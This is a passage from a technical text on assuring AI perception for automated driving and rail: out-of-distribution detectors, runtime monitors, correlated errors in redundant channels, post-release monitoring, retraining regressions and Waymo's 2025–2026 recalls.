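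A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each image, or the network's response to it, with what is normal for the training data, and rejects images that differ too much. Henriksson and colleagues tested three such detectors, which they call supervisors. The simplest rejects an image if the highest softmax confidence is low. The second, ODIN, changes the image slightly and rescales the scores, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. The third, OpenMax, adds a class for unknown inputs, based on how much the network's response differs from its responses to the training images.

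They combined each detector with four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar images came from three sources. For each combination, they set the threshold so that the detector rejected 95% of the unfamiliar images, then counted how many familiar ones it also rejected:

| Unfamiliar images | Familiar images rejected, best combination | Familiar images rejected, worst combination |
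|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 200 everyday classes | 46% | 72% |
| House numbers | 10% | 67% |
| Random noise | 0.5% | 99.8% |

The first row is partly unfair to the detectors, because some of the 200 classes also occur in CIFAR-10. The experiment is several years old and used tiny images, so the percentages don't predict how a current detector would perform in a car. The spread within each row is more useful, because it shows that the same detector could work well on one network and fail on another. The best network for house numbers was not the best for noise. Even when versions of a network differed in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, how well a detector separated familiar images from house numbers could differ by up to 20 points. A developer who retrains the classifier therefore has to test the detector again, even if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

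When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a detector that rejects 10% of familiar inputs will produce mostly needless rejections. If one road sign in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in 100,000 encounters a detector that matched the best result for house numbers would reject 95 of the 100 unfamiliar signs and about 10,000 of the familiar ones. Fewer than one rejection in 100 would concern an unfamiliar sign. Raising the threshold reduces needless rejections but lets more unfamiliar signs through, and lowering it does the opposite.

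A perception model can also be right about an unfamiliar input. In the SMIRK project, the model that rejects unfamiliar images discarded many correct detections of a construction worker. A detector of unfamiliar inputs also cannot be expected to reject an ordinary-looking stop sign that the classifier misses. The developer therefore needs to know how many of the classifier's actual misses the detector catches, and a test with images of house numbers or noise does not measure this.

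### Rule-based monitors and fallbacks

A monitor can also check the output against fixed rules, whether or not the input is familiar. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) describe one for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule, first written in plain language, is that while an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They translate the rule into a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program generates the monitor from it. The monitor needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

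In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any sign of trouble in the rest of the system. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reported that a person who had just been close ahead was missing from the output. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

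The detection rate of 93.5% is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could be as low as 79%. Yang and Wang used the same rule to define a failure and to build the monitor, so the experiment does not show how often the monitor would detect other kinds of dangerous errors. Because the monitor works from the detector's output, it cannot catch a pedestrian the detector never reports. To close the gap that the statue revealed, Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can apply this rule to labelled recordings, but it cannot be applied on the road, where there are no labels to identify real pedestrians.

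There were no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which gives a calculated upper limit of 3.6% per run for the true rate. If a run represents one minute of driving, that limit still allows about two false alarms an hour. Two an hour would be tolerable if the car only eased off the accelerator each time, but far too many if it braked hard.

What the car does after an alarm is therefore part of the judgement. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses:

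- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle goes into a state of minimal risk, for instance through a controlled emergency stop.
- **Fail-operational:** a second component takes over, preferably a simpler one without AI.
- **Fail-degraded:** the car continues more slowly, keeps a larger distance and asks the driver to take over.

The fallback has to be safer than the perception output it replaces, and whether it is depends on the function. If the system cannot confidently identify a sign ahead as a stop sign or rule it out, the car can slow down until the system can. If emergency braking rejects an unfamiliar object and the car continues as though the road were clear, the fallback is the most dangerous response available. Carmakers also have fewer good options than railways. The signals behind a train normally protect it when it stops on open track, but a car that stops on a motorway becomes an obstacle.

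### Why two channels miss the same signs

The traditional remedy for an unreliable component is to add another one. If two channels each miss 1% of stop signs, independently of each other, and the car stops when either reports one, the car will miss one sign in 10,000. It will miss more if the channels tend to miss the same signs.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, why this usually fails. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is hard for every team. Their model carries over to perception. Let θ be the probability that a channel misses the sign in a given scene. A channel's overall miss rate is the mean of θ over all scenes. If the two channels are equally good in every scene, and their misses are independent within any one scene, both miss with probability θ × θ. Over all scenes this gives

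rate at which both miss = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if all scenes are equally hard, so in practice the pair does worse than predicted. The excess can be large:

| Scenes | Share of all scenes | One channel misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard, such as low sun behind the sign | 1% | 91% | 83% |
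| All | 100% | 1.01% | 0.83% |

Each channel misses 1% of signs when tested individually. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same sign about 0.01% of the time. The actual rate is some 80 times higher, and the second channel prevents only 18% of the first one's misses. The individual test results would not reveal this.

The result changes if different scenes are hard for the two channels. Suppose the second channel also misses 91% of signs in 1% of scenes, but those scenes are ordinary for the first channel. The two channels then both miss 0.0019% of signs, which is about a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent and just within the permitted rate of one in 50,000. A second channel is therefore most useful when it relies on a different source of information, such as a map, which low sun does not affect.

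Test results support the assumption that difficulty is concentrated in particular scenes. Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, searched for chains of changes to an image, such as rain followed by blur, that make a network fail to find railway tracks. The weaknesses they found involved particular combinations of changes applied to particular groups of similar images. Even two measurements from one sensor can share errors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a camera that derives an object's speed from changes in its position, which makes the errors in position and speed correlated. Comparing the two is therefore a weaker check than it would be if their errors were independent.

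Adding a second channel to reduce misses can also increase false alarms. If the car stops whenever either channel reports a sign, the two channels' false alarms add up, except where they coincide, so developers have to check that the false-alarm rate is still acceptable. If the car stops only when both channels agree, false alarms become rarer, but the car misses every sign that either channel misses.

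### How strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the effect in pairs of simple neural networks. One pair read handwritten letters and another classified CIFAR-10 images. The researchers varied whether the two networks had the same training data, the same architecture and the same method of setting their initial values. They then calculated the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images:

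| Training data | Handwritten letters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlation between their errors, while using a different architecture hardly changed it. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the errors were independent in every configuration. Training the networks explicitly to fail on different images could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

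The correlation was highest where the networks were most certain. It was at least 0.99 for the eighth of the images with the least uncertainty, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 for the eighth with the most. Errors are rare among the certain answers, but when one network makes such an error, the other nearly always does too. Checking that two networks agree therefore provides little protection against the confident errors that a confidence threshold also misses.

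For two channels with the same small miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, Gottschalk and colleagues derive a simple approximation:

rate at which both miss ≈ ρp + p²

If each channel misses 1% of signs and the correlation between their misses is 0.57, the lowest measured, both channels miss the same sign in 0.58% of cases. Getting close to the 0.01% expected from independent channels would require a correlation no larger than about 0.01.

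These were small networks with error rates from about 9% to 34%, so we cannot assume the same correlations in a car. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not directly apply to combinations of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), because these sensors differ physically. They imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more than the other measures did, but not enough to achieve the savings in test data that independent channels would bring.

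Those savings are why developers care so much about independence. If two channels are independent, each may miss one stop sign in 224, and both will miss the same sign only about once in 50,000. Showing this takes about 825 encounters without a miss for each channel, instead of 150,000 for the whole system. Betschinske and colleagues describe this way of dividing a validation target among redundant channels and require an analysis of the channels' independence. If the channels are dependent, the statistical model has to allow for that. One candidate is the beta-binomial model, in which the error probability varies from case to case, much as θ does above.

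If a developer assumed independence and the correlation were really 0.57, the pair would miss nearly 130 times as many signs as permitted. The developer therefore has to show that the correlation is low, which takes about 135,000 encounters on Gottschalk and colleagues' figures and removes almost all of the saving in testing. Independence reduces testing only if there is evidence for it from outside the test, such as an understanding of why the two channels fail.

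### The freight-train calculation

The most detailed positive case comes from railways. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that obstacle detection for driverless freight trains is certifiable today, even with cameras alone. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed tracks where obstacles are not expected. The freight trains would run without staff on the open European network, at up to 120 km/h. The researchers set that limit because they found no reliable error rates for faster trains, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

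*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), on which the report builds, gives the full calculation. Each detection module has two cameras and two channels, one using a neural network and the other preferably using conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three such modules and brakes as soon as they disagree, so it fails to react only if all six channels miss the obstacle. The target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, the tolerable rate for SIL 3, the second-highest integrity level in IEC 61508.

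| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | assumed from published error rates | 4% |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.16% |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Dangerous misses per hour, with two obstacles or degraded images a day | 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module's rate would be hundreds of times too high, whether it is the 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour given in the paper or the 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour calculated from the same inputs. The whole margin therefore comes from multiplying six error rates, which is valid only if the six channels are independent.

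Gleirscher and colleagues support this assumption differently at each level. For hardware, they use separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, which is a strong argument against shared electrical faults. They accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can blind both cameras, but expect at least one channel to detect that its images have no shapes or contain only noise, and trigger a stop. This check works better for dense fog than for dusk, low sun or light rain, which can hide an obstacle while the rest of the image looks normal.

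Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the two image-processing programs in a module. A known method identifies which pixels led each program to its answer, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. They conclude that if the sets are independent, the programs' misses are too. This doesn't follow, because a program that relies on an obstacle's outline and one that relies on its surface can both miss a grey object in front of grey ballast. The test could also reject a good pair, because two programs that correctly recognize an obstacle should both depend on the pixels that show it.

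The paper describes the three modules as independent, "that is, differently trained and with different image recognition software", but does not test their independence. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on separate data still had error correlations of at least 0.57.

A small shared weakness is enough to overturn the result. At two obstacles a day, the target is met only if all six channels miss the same obstacle no more than about once in every 830,000 obstacles. If one obstacle in 100,000, perhaps a dark tarpaulin at dusk, is undetectable for all of them, the rate of dangerous misses rises to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target, while each channel's measured miss rate rises only from 4% to 4.001%. To rule out such a weakness by testing alone, the developers would need about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, which would take more than 3,000 years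 with a single train that met two a day.

Peleska and colleagues propose tests for types of obstacle that a network has not learned to recognize. They group the possible images into classes, each containing images that the network treats alike, draw samples until every known class has occurred, and estimate the probability that another class remains undiscovered. They add this probability to the channel's error rate. This makes the 4% error rate for one channel more credible, but it does not show whether the other five would miss the same obstacle. Adding radar or lidar, which they also suggest, would do more to make the channels independent, because those sensors do not depend on daylight or image contrast.

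The claim that the system is certifiable today also depends on the choice of standard. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, accepts redundancy only against random hardware faults. They therefore use UL 4600, which lets the developer account for a trained network's remaining errors. The railway field has not generally adopted this approach. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) states that deep learning models have no standardized certification pathway and calls this a major barrier to their use in safety-critical railway subsystems.

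### Independent checkers, and measuring the second channel where the first one fails

A second channel can check the learned component's output without repeating the whole task. In certified control, the learned component supplies evidence for each detection, and a simple conventional program checks that evidence before the vehicle relies on the detection. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) applies this to a simulated train that reads signals. The checker rejected all false detections in a simple environment, but also some correct ones, and a checker of this kind cannot supply detections that the learned component missed. If a signal changed to stop after the train had recognized it as permission to proceed, a missed or rejected detection could still make the train run past it. The likelihood of dangerous situations remained high.

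A map can indicate stop signs that the classifier misses. Suppose the car stops if either the classifier or the map indicates a stop sign, and the map lacks 1% of stop signs. The classifier may then miss 0.2% of signs (one in 500), as the one at the beginning of this section does, because the map would lack only 1% of those, leaving one sign in 50,000 undetected.

However, the 0.2% miss rate must hold for the signs that the map lacks, which are not typical. Many are new or temporary, and they may stand at roadworks on portable frames, half hidden by machinery. If the classifier misses 5% of them, the car drives through one stop sign in 2,000, which is 25 times the permitted rate.

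The developer can avoid assuming independence by directly measuring how often the classifier misses stop signs that are not on the map. About 1,500 encounters with such signs, without a single miss, would show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses no more than 0.2% of them. In ordinary driving, the vehicle would pass about 150,000 stop signs before meeting that many unmapped ones, but the developer can look for them at places such as roadworks and junctions that have changed since the last survey. The combined failure rate also depends on the share of stop signs missing from the map, assumed here to be 1%, so the developer has to check that figure at a random sample of junctions.

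## Keeping the judgement valid after release: monitoring, retraining and changes of use

A test result applies to one version of the software and to the roads as they were during the test. After release, road authorities put up new signs, the map goes out of date, and the developer retrains the classifier. Any of these changes can raise the miss rate above the permitted one in 50,000, and the car can't detect any of them as a fault.

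### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require in operation

Clause 13 of ISO 21448, as Reichenbächer and colleagues summarize it, requires the manufacturer to define a field monitoring process before release and run it while customers use the function. The risk evaluation may need to be reopened if someone discovers a previously unidentified hazard, functional insufficiency or triggering condition, or if an assumption about the environment or the traffic rules no longer holds. The clause also contains a process for evaluating and resolving issues found through monitoring. Betschinske and colleagues mention another task, checking whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

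*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that monitoring in service becomes essential if rare hazardous scenarios form a heavy tail, because developers may be unable to do enough testing to find them before release.

According to the standard, vehicles with higher levels of automation may need an on-board recorder, which could capture scenarios in which the system made an emergency reaction, the driver unexpectedly took over, or the car went into a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes this kind of monitoring for BMW's Personal Pilot L3 and gives an analysis of minimal risk manoeuvres in customers' cars as an example. It reports that all parameters are within the expected norms, but the framework's own developers made this assessment.

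All three kinds of event occur only if the system or the driver notices a problem. A driverless car that overlooks a stop sign and crosses an empty junction does not brake, hand over or stop, so the recorder saves nothing. A developer who relied on these events alone could conclude from a month without recordings that the classifier had missed no signs.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on AI systems in operation, whose topics include field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, countermeasures against risks found in the field, and retraining followed by renewed validation, approval and deployment. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to service. Its main addition to ISO 21448 is therefore to treat retraining as a change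 that needs its own evidence, even if the function is meant to stay the same.

### Recording data that can reveal a miss

A large fleet soon encounters enough stop signs to check the permitted miss rate. At five signs an hour, 10,000 cars pass 150,000 stop signs in three hours of driving. But the developer can use these encounters only if something other than the classifier shows that a sign was there. Several records can do this, and each leaves out some of the misses:

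| What to record | Misses it can reveal | Misses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the map has a stop sign and the classifier reported none | Misses of mapped signs | Signs that the map lacks |
| What other cars reported at the same place | Signs that one car missed and others recognized | Signs that every car misses |
| Distance at which the classifier first recognized each sign | None directly, but late recognitions show where misses are likely | Signs it never recognized |
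| Sudden braking by the driver near a junction | Misses that the driver noticed | Misses with an inattentive driver, or none |
| Video clips saved at random times | Any sign that a person can see in the clip | Most rare misses, unless there are very many clips |
| Crashes, complaints and traffic fines | Misses with consequences | Misses at empty junctions |

The car has to keep the last half minute or so of video in a buffer, because the sign may already be behind it when the driver brakes. It should also store the software version, the weather, the light and the state of the camera with each event. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* includes a sample requirement to check the sensors' calibration every ten minutes and to recalibrate or switch to another sensing mode if the camera image is off by more than two pixels. With a log of those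 checks, the developer could tell whether a cluster of misses came from a displaced camera. The developer also needs the number of encounters in each condition to calculate a miss rate. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that storage, bandwidth and the protection of personal data limit how much a customer's car can send.

Two methods of finding misses can be combined to estimate how many misses neither method found. Suppose the map comparison finds 40 misses in a month and reports from other cars find 30, with 20 found by both. The reports then include half of the misses that the map comparison found. If the methods are independent, the reports also include about half of all misses, so there were about 60. Together the two methods found 50, which leaves about ten that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because a half-hidden temporary sign is likely to be absent from the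 map and also hard for other cars to recognize.

The developer also has to decide in advance which results will lead to action. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes certification objectives under which an applicant should identify the data to record and define "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods". The paper proposes a score for how well an input fits the conditions covered by the development data, and suggests recording it in operation. It notes that the score alone does not show that the inputs have shifted, and that safety targets and evaluation periods have to be decided separately.

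For automated stopping, for example, a first fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day, might pass 112,000 stop signs in four weeks. At the permitted rate, it would miss an average of 2.2 of them. The developer could decide to restrict the function if the fleet misses six or more signs in that time. A classifier at the permitted rate would reach this threshold in 3% of four-week periods, and one at five times the permitted rate would reach it in 97%.

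Those figures assume that the developer finds every miss. If the developer finds only 40% of them, the classifier with five times the acceptable miss rate reaches the threshold in 29% of periods. The developer therefore has to estimate the share of misses found and lower the threshold to match.

### Reversals after retraining

Retraining a classifier to correct one kind of error can introduce others. If monitoring shows that it often misses snow-covered stop signs, its developers can add images of such signs and retrain it. Retraining can change all of the model's parameters, including those needed to recognize signs in sunshine. It reduces the average error over the training images, but that average can fall even if the new version misreads some signs that the old one recognized. Researchers who study model updates call these new errors negative flips.

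The developer can't see them in the overall accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, while 1% of the previously correct answers become wrong. On a test set of 10,000 signs, the two versions then compare as follows:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 195 | 305 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

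The update fixes 195 errors and introduces 95, so almost a quarter of the new version's errors are new. The two accuracy figures alone would be consistent with any number of new errors from 0 to 400.

For the road agency, this update is an improvement as long as the new errors are no more serious than the old ones. It saves 100 corrections per 10,000 signs, although clerks who have learned where the old version fails will need to check for errors in different places. For automated stopping, the update could be disastrous. If the new version misses 1% of the stop signs that the old one recognized, the car will drive through that 1%, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

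Developers can make reversals rarer on the training images by penalizing the new version during training for errors on images that the old version classified correctly. This does not guarantee fewer reversals on other images. The reversal rate also depends on the model, the data and the training procedure, so developers have to measure it for every update.

### Evidence that survives an update

Retraining a classifier generally invalidates the evidence about its behaviour but not the evidence about its use. The hazard analysis, the acceptance criterion, the traffic figures (such as how often a car meets crossing traffic at a stop sign) and the labels on old test recordings all stay valid if the function and its area of operation do not change.

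The developer has to measure the error rates again for each condition, not only overall. The developer also has to recheck the calibration of confidence scores, produce a new table of error limits for any uncertainty wrapper, and retest any detector of unfamiliar images. If the safety argument relies on a map to indicate signs the classifier misses, the developer has to repeat the test on unmapped signs. Earlier trials of driver supervision may also no longer apply.

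The simplest way to renew the main result is to run the new version on the labelled recordings of the original 150,000 encounters. If it misses none, the result supports the same limit as before, as long as the customers' cars still have the same camera and the developers never used these recordings to train or select a version.

Developers who have used the old recordings in this way need fresh ones, which have no labels yet. A comparison of versions can save most of the labelling, because every reversal is also a disagreement between the old and new versions. The developers run both on new footage and have people examine only the clips on which the two disagree. If that happens in 0.5% of 300,000 encounters, people have to examine 1,500 clips. Should none of these turn out to be a stop sign that only the old version recognized, the reversal rate is at most 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.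 The limit for the new version then follows from

miss rate of new version ≤ miss rate of old version + reversal rate

The old version therefore needs some margin below the limit. If earlier tests showed only that it met the limit of 2 misses in 100,000 encounters, even a small reversal rate could put the new version over it. An old version shown to miss at most 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss, would leave enough margin. The confidence in the sum is then at least 90%, not 95%, because either of the two limits being added could be wrong.

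#### Agreed change plans and fresh approval

Medical device regulation has gone further than the car standards in permitting reuse of an earlier approval. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a procedure in which the manufacturer submits a plan with the original application, stating which modifications the manufacturer intends to make and how it will implement and monitor them. Retraining with additional data under the plan needs no new approval. The manufacturer must also describe in advance the performance measures and the patient groups on which it will check them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) takes a similar position for AI systems in general. Retraining can be part of an agreed protocol, but the system needs reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated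 risk.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, support renewing the safety case step by step. They use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers attach possible counterarguments, known as defeaters, to the claims and must refute each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For the stop-sign classifier, "the model has been retrained since this test" would be a defeater for the measured miss rate but not for the traffic figures. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, warn that updating such a case by hand is slow and prone to inconsistencies when a system changes quickly.

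ISO/PAS 8800 is formally stricter, because it requires re-approval of any modified AI system. In practice, the two approaches could be similar. A carmaker could agree on the tests and pass marks in advance and treat a pass as the basis for re-approval. It would still have to run the tests on every version, but it would not have to discuss the method each time.

The main dispute is whether a plan written in advance can catch an unexpected change. The 96% version in the example above would meet a plan that requires only higher overall accuracy. It would fail a plan that also limits reversals on stop signs, but even testing under that plan might miss a new weakness in conditions missing from the test recordings, so a developer who reuses an old argument should first release the new version to a small part of the fleet.

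### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Recalls of Waymo's driverless taxis show how difficult it can be to establish that an update has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses. This caused no collisions with people near the buses or with other vehicles, and the sensors remained "fully functional". The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November 2025 release. The start date suggests that the August release introduced the behaviour, which would make it a regression, but the date alone does not prove this.

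A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the late-2025 update had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The update therefore did not eliminate the behaviour, but it may have reduced it. The recalled software was on the road for only eleven weeks and its successors for about a year, so with an unchanged fleet and violation rate, more than 80% of the violations would come after the update. If the update had halved the rate, the share would still be about 70%. To judge the update, the investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

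In a second case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing six events on 20 April 2026, including one from 11 April, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and reported the defect to the regulator in June. NHTSA (2026) reported 3,871 affected units and said the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that the recall lists at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

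The notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, lists two possible causes. The car wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" it failed to recognize the construction zone. Only the second is a perception error, and the distinction matters for the remedy because better recognition does not help if the car detects the barrier and still drives past it. Similarly, in a May 2026 Waymo recall, cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the incident, which reduces exposure without retraining.

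On 16 June, Waymo began installing software that detects when a car is in a construction zone and avoids entering one, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The clearest public check on this change came in November, when California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo halted freeway driving throughout the United States and filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy, The Straits Times reports. Waymo said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

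The June update evidently did not cover every way a car could end up in a closed lane. Cones, barriers, lorries and arrow boards can close a lane in many combinations, so a test on the 13 known incidents could show that the software now handles those scenes, but not that it recognizes closures in general. A better check would use a random sample of current roadworks, including some set up after the developers finished the update.

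### When to assess again

Some changes invalidate part of the judgement even if no incident has occurred. The developer can list them before release, together with the work that each one requires:

| Change | What is no longer reliable | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone new uses the output, as when an inventory becomes a map for cars | The list of consequences | Trace each wrong output to possible harm and derive new error limits |
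| New region or season | The mix of conditions, sign designs and traffic figures | Test the new conditions and recalculate the overall rates |
| New sensor | Error rates, calibration and monitor thresholds | Test on recordings from the new sensor |
| Less human review | The chance that somebody corrects an error | Recalculate the permitted error rate |
| Retrained model | All measured behaviour of the classifier | Repeat the tests and count reversals |

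ISO points out that a sensor's position and the optical properties of the windscreen can affect the safety of the function, so a change of glass supplier may call for new tests even if the camera stays the same. ISO also notes that validation targets depend on the market, so a target met in one country cannot simply be carried over to another.

A reduction in human review is the easiest change to overlook, because the software stays the same. If clerks catch nine in ten wrong entries and the agency then stops the review, ten times as many errors reach the users of the database, even though the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

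Changes like this often happen gradually. An agency may review every entry in the first year, half in the second and a tenth in the third, without ever deciding to end the review. A numerical trigger for reassessment helps. In the earlier example of day and night driving, the classifier reaches its permitted miss rate when 20% of encounters are at night, so its developer could require a new assessment once night encounters in customers' cars pass 15%.
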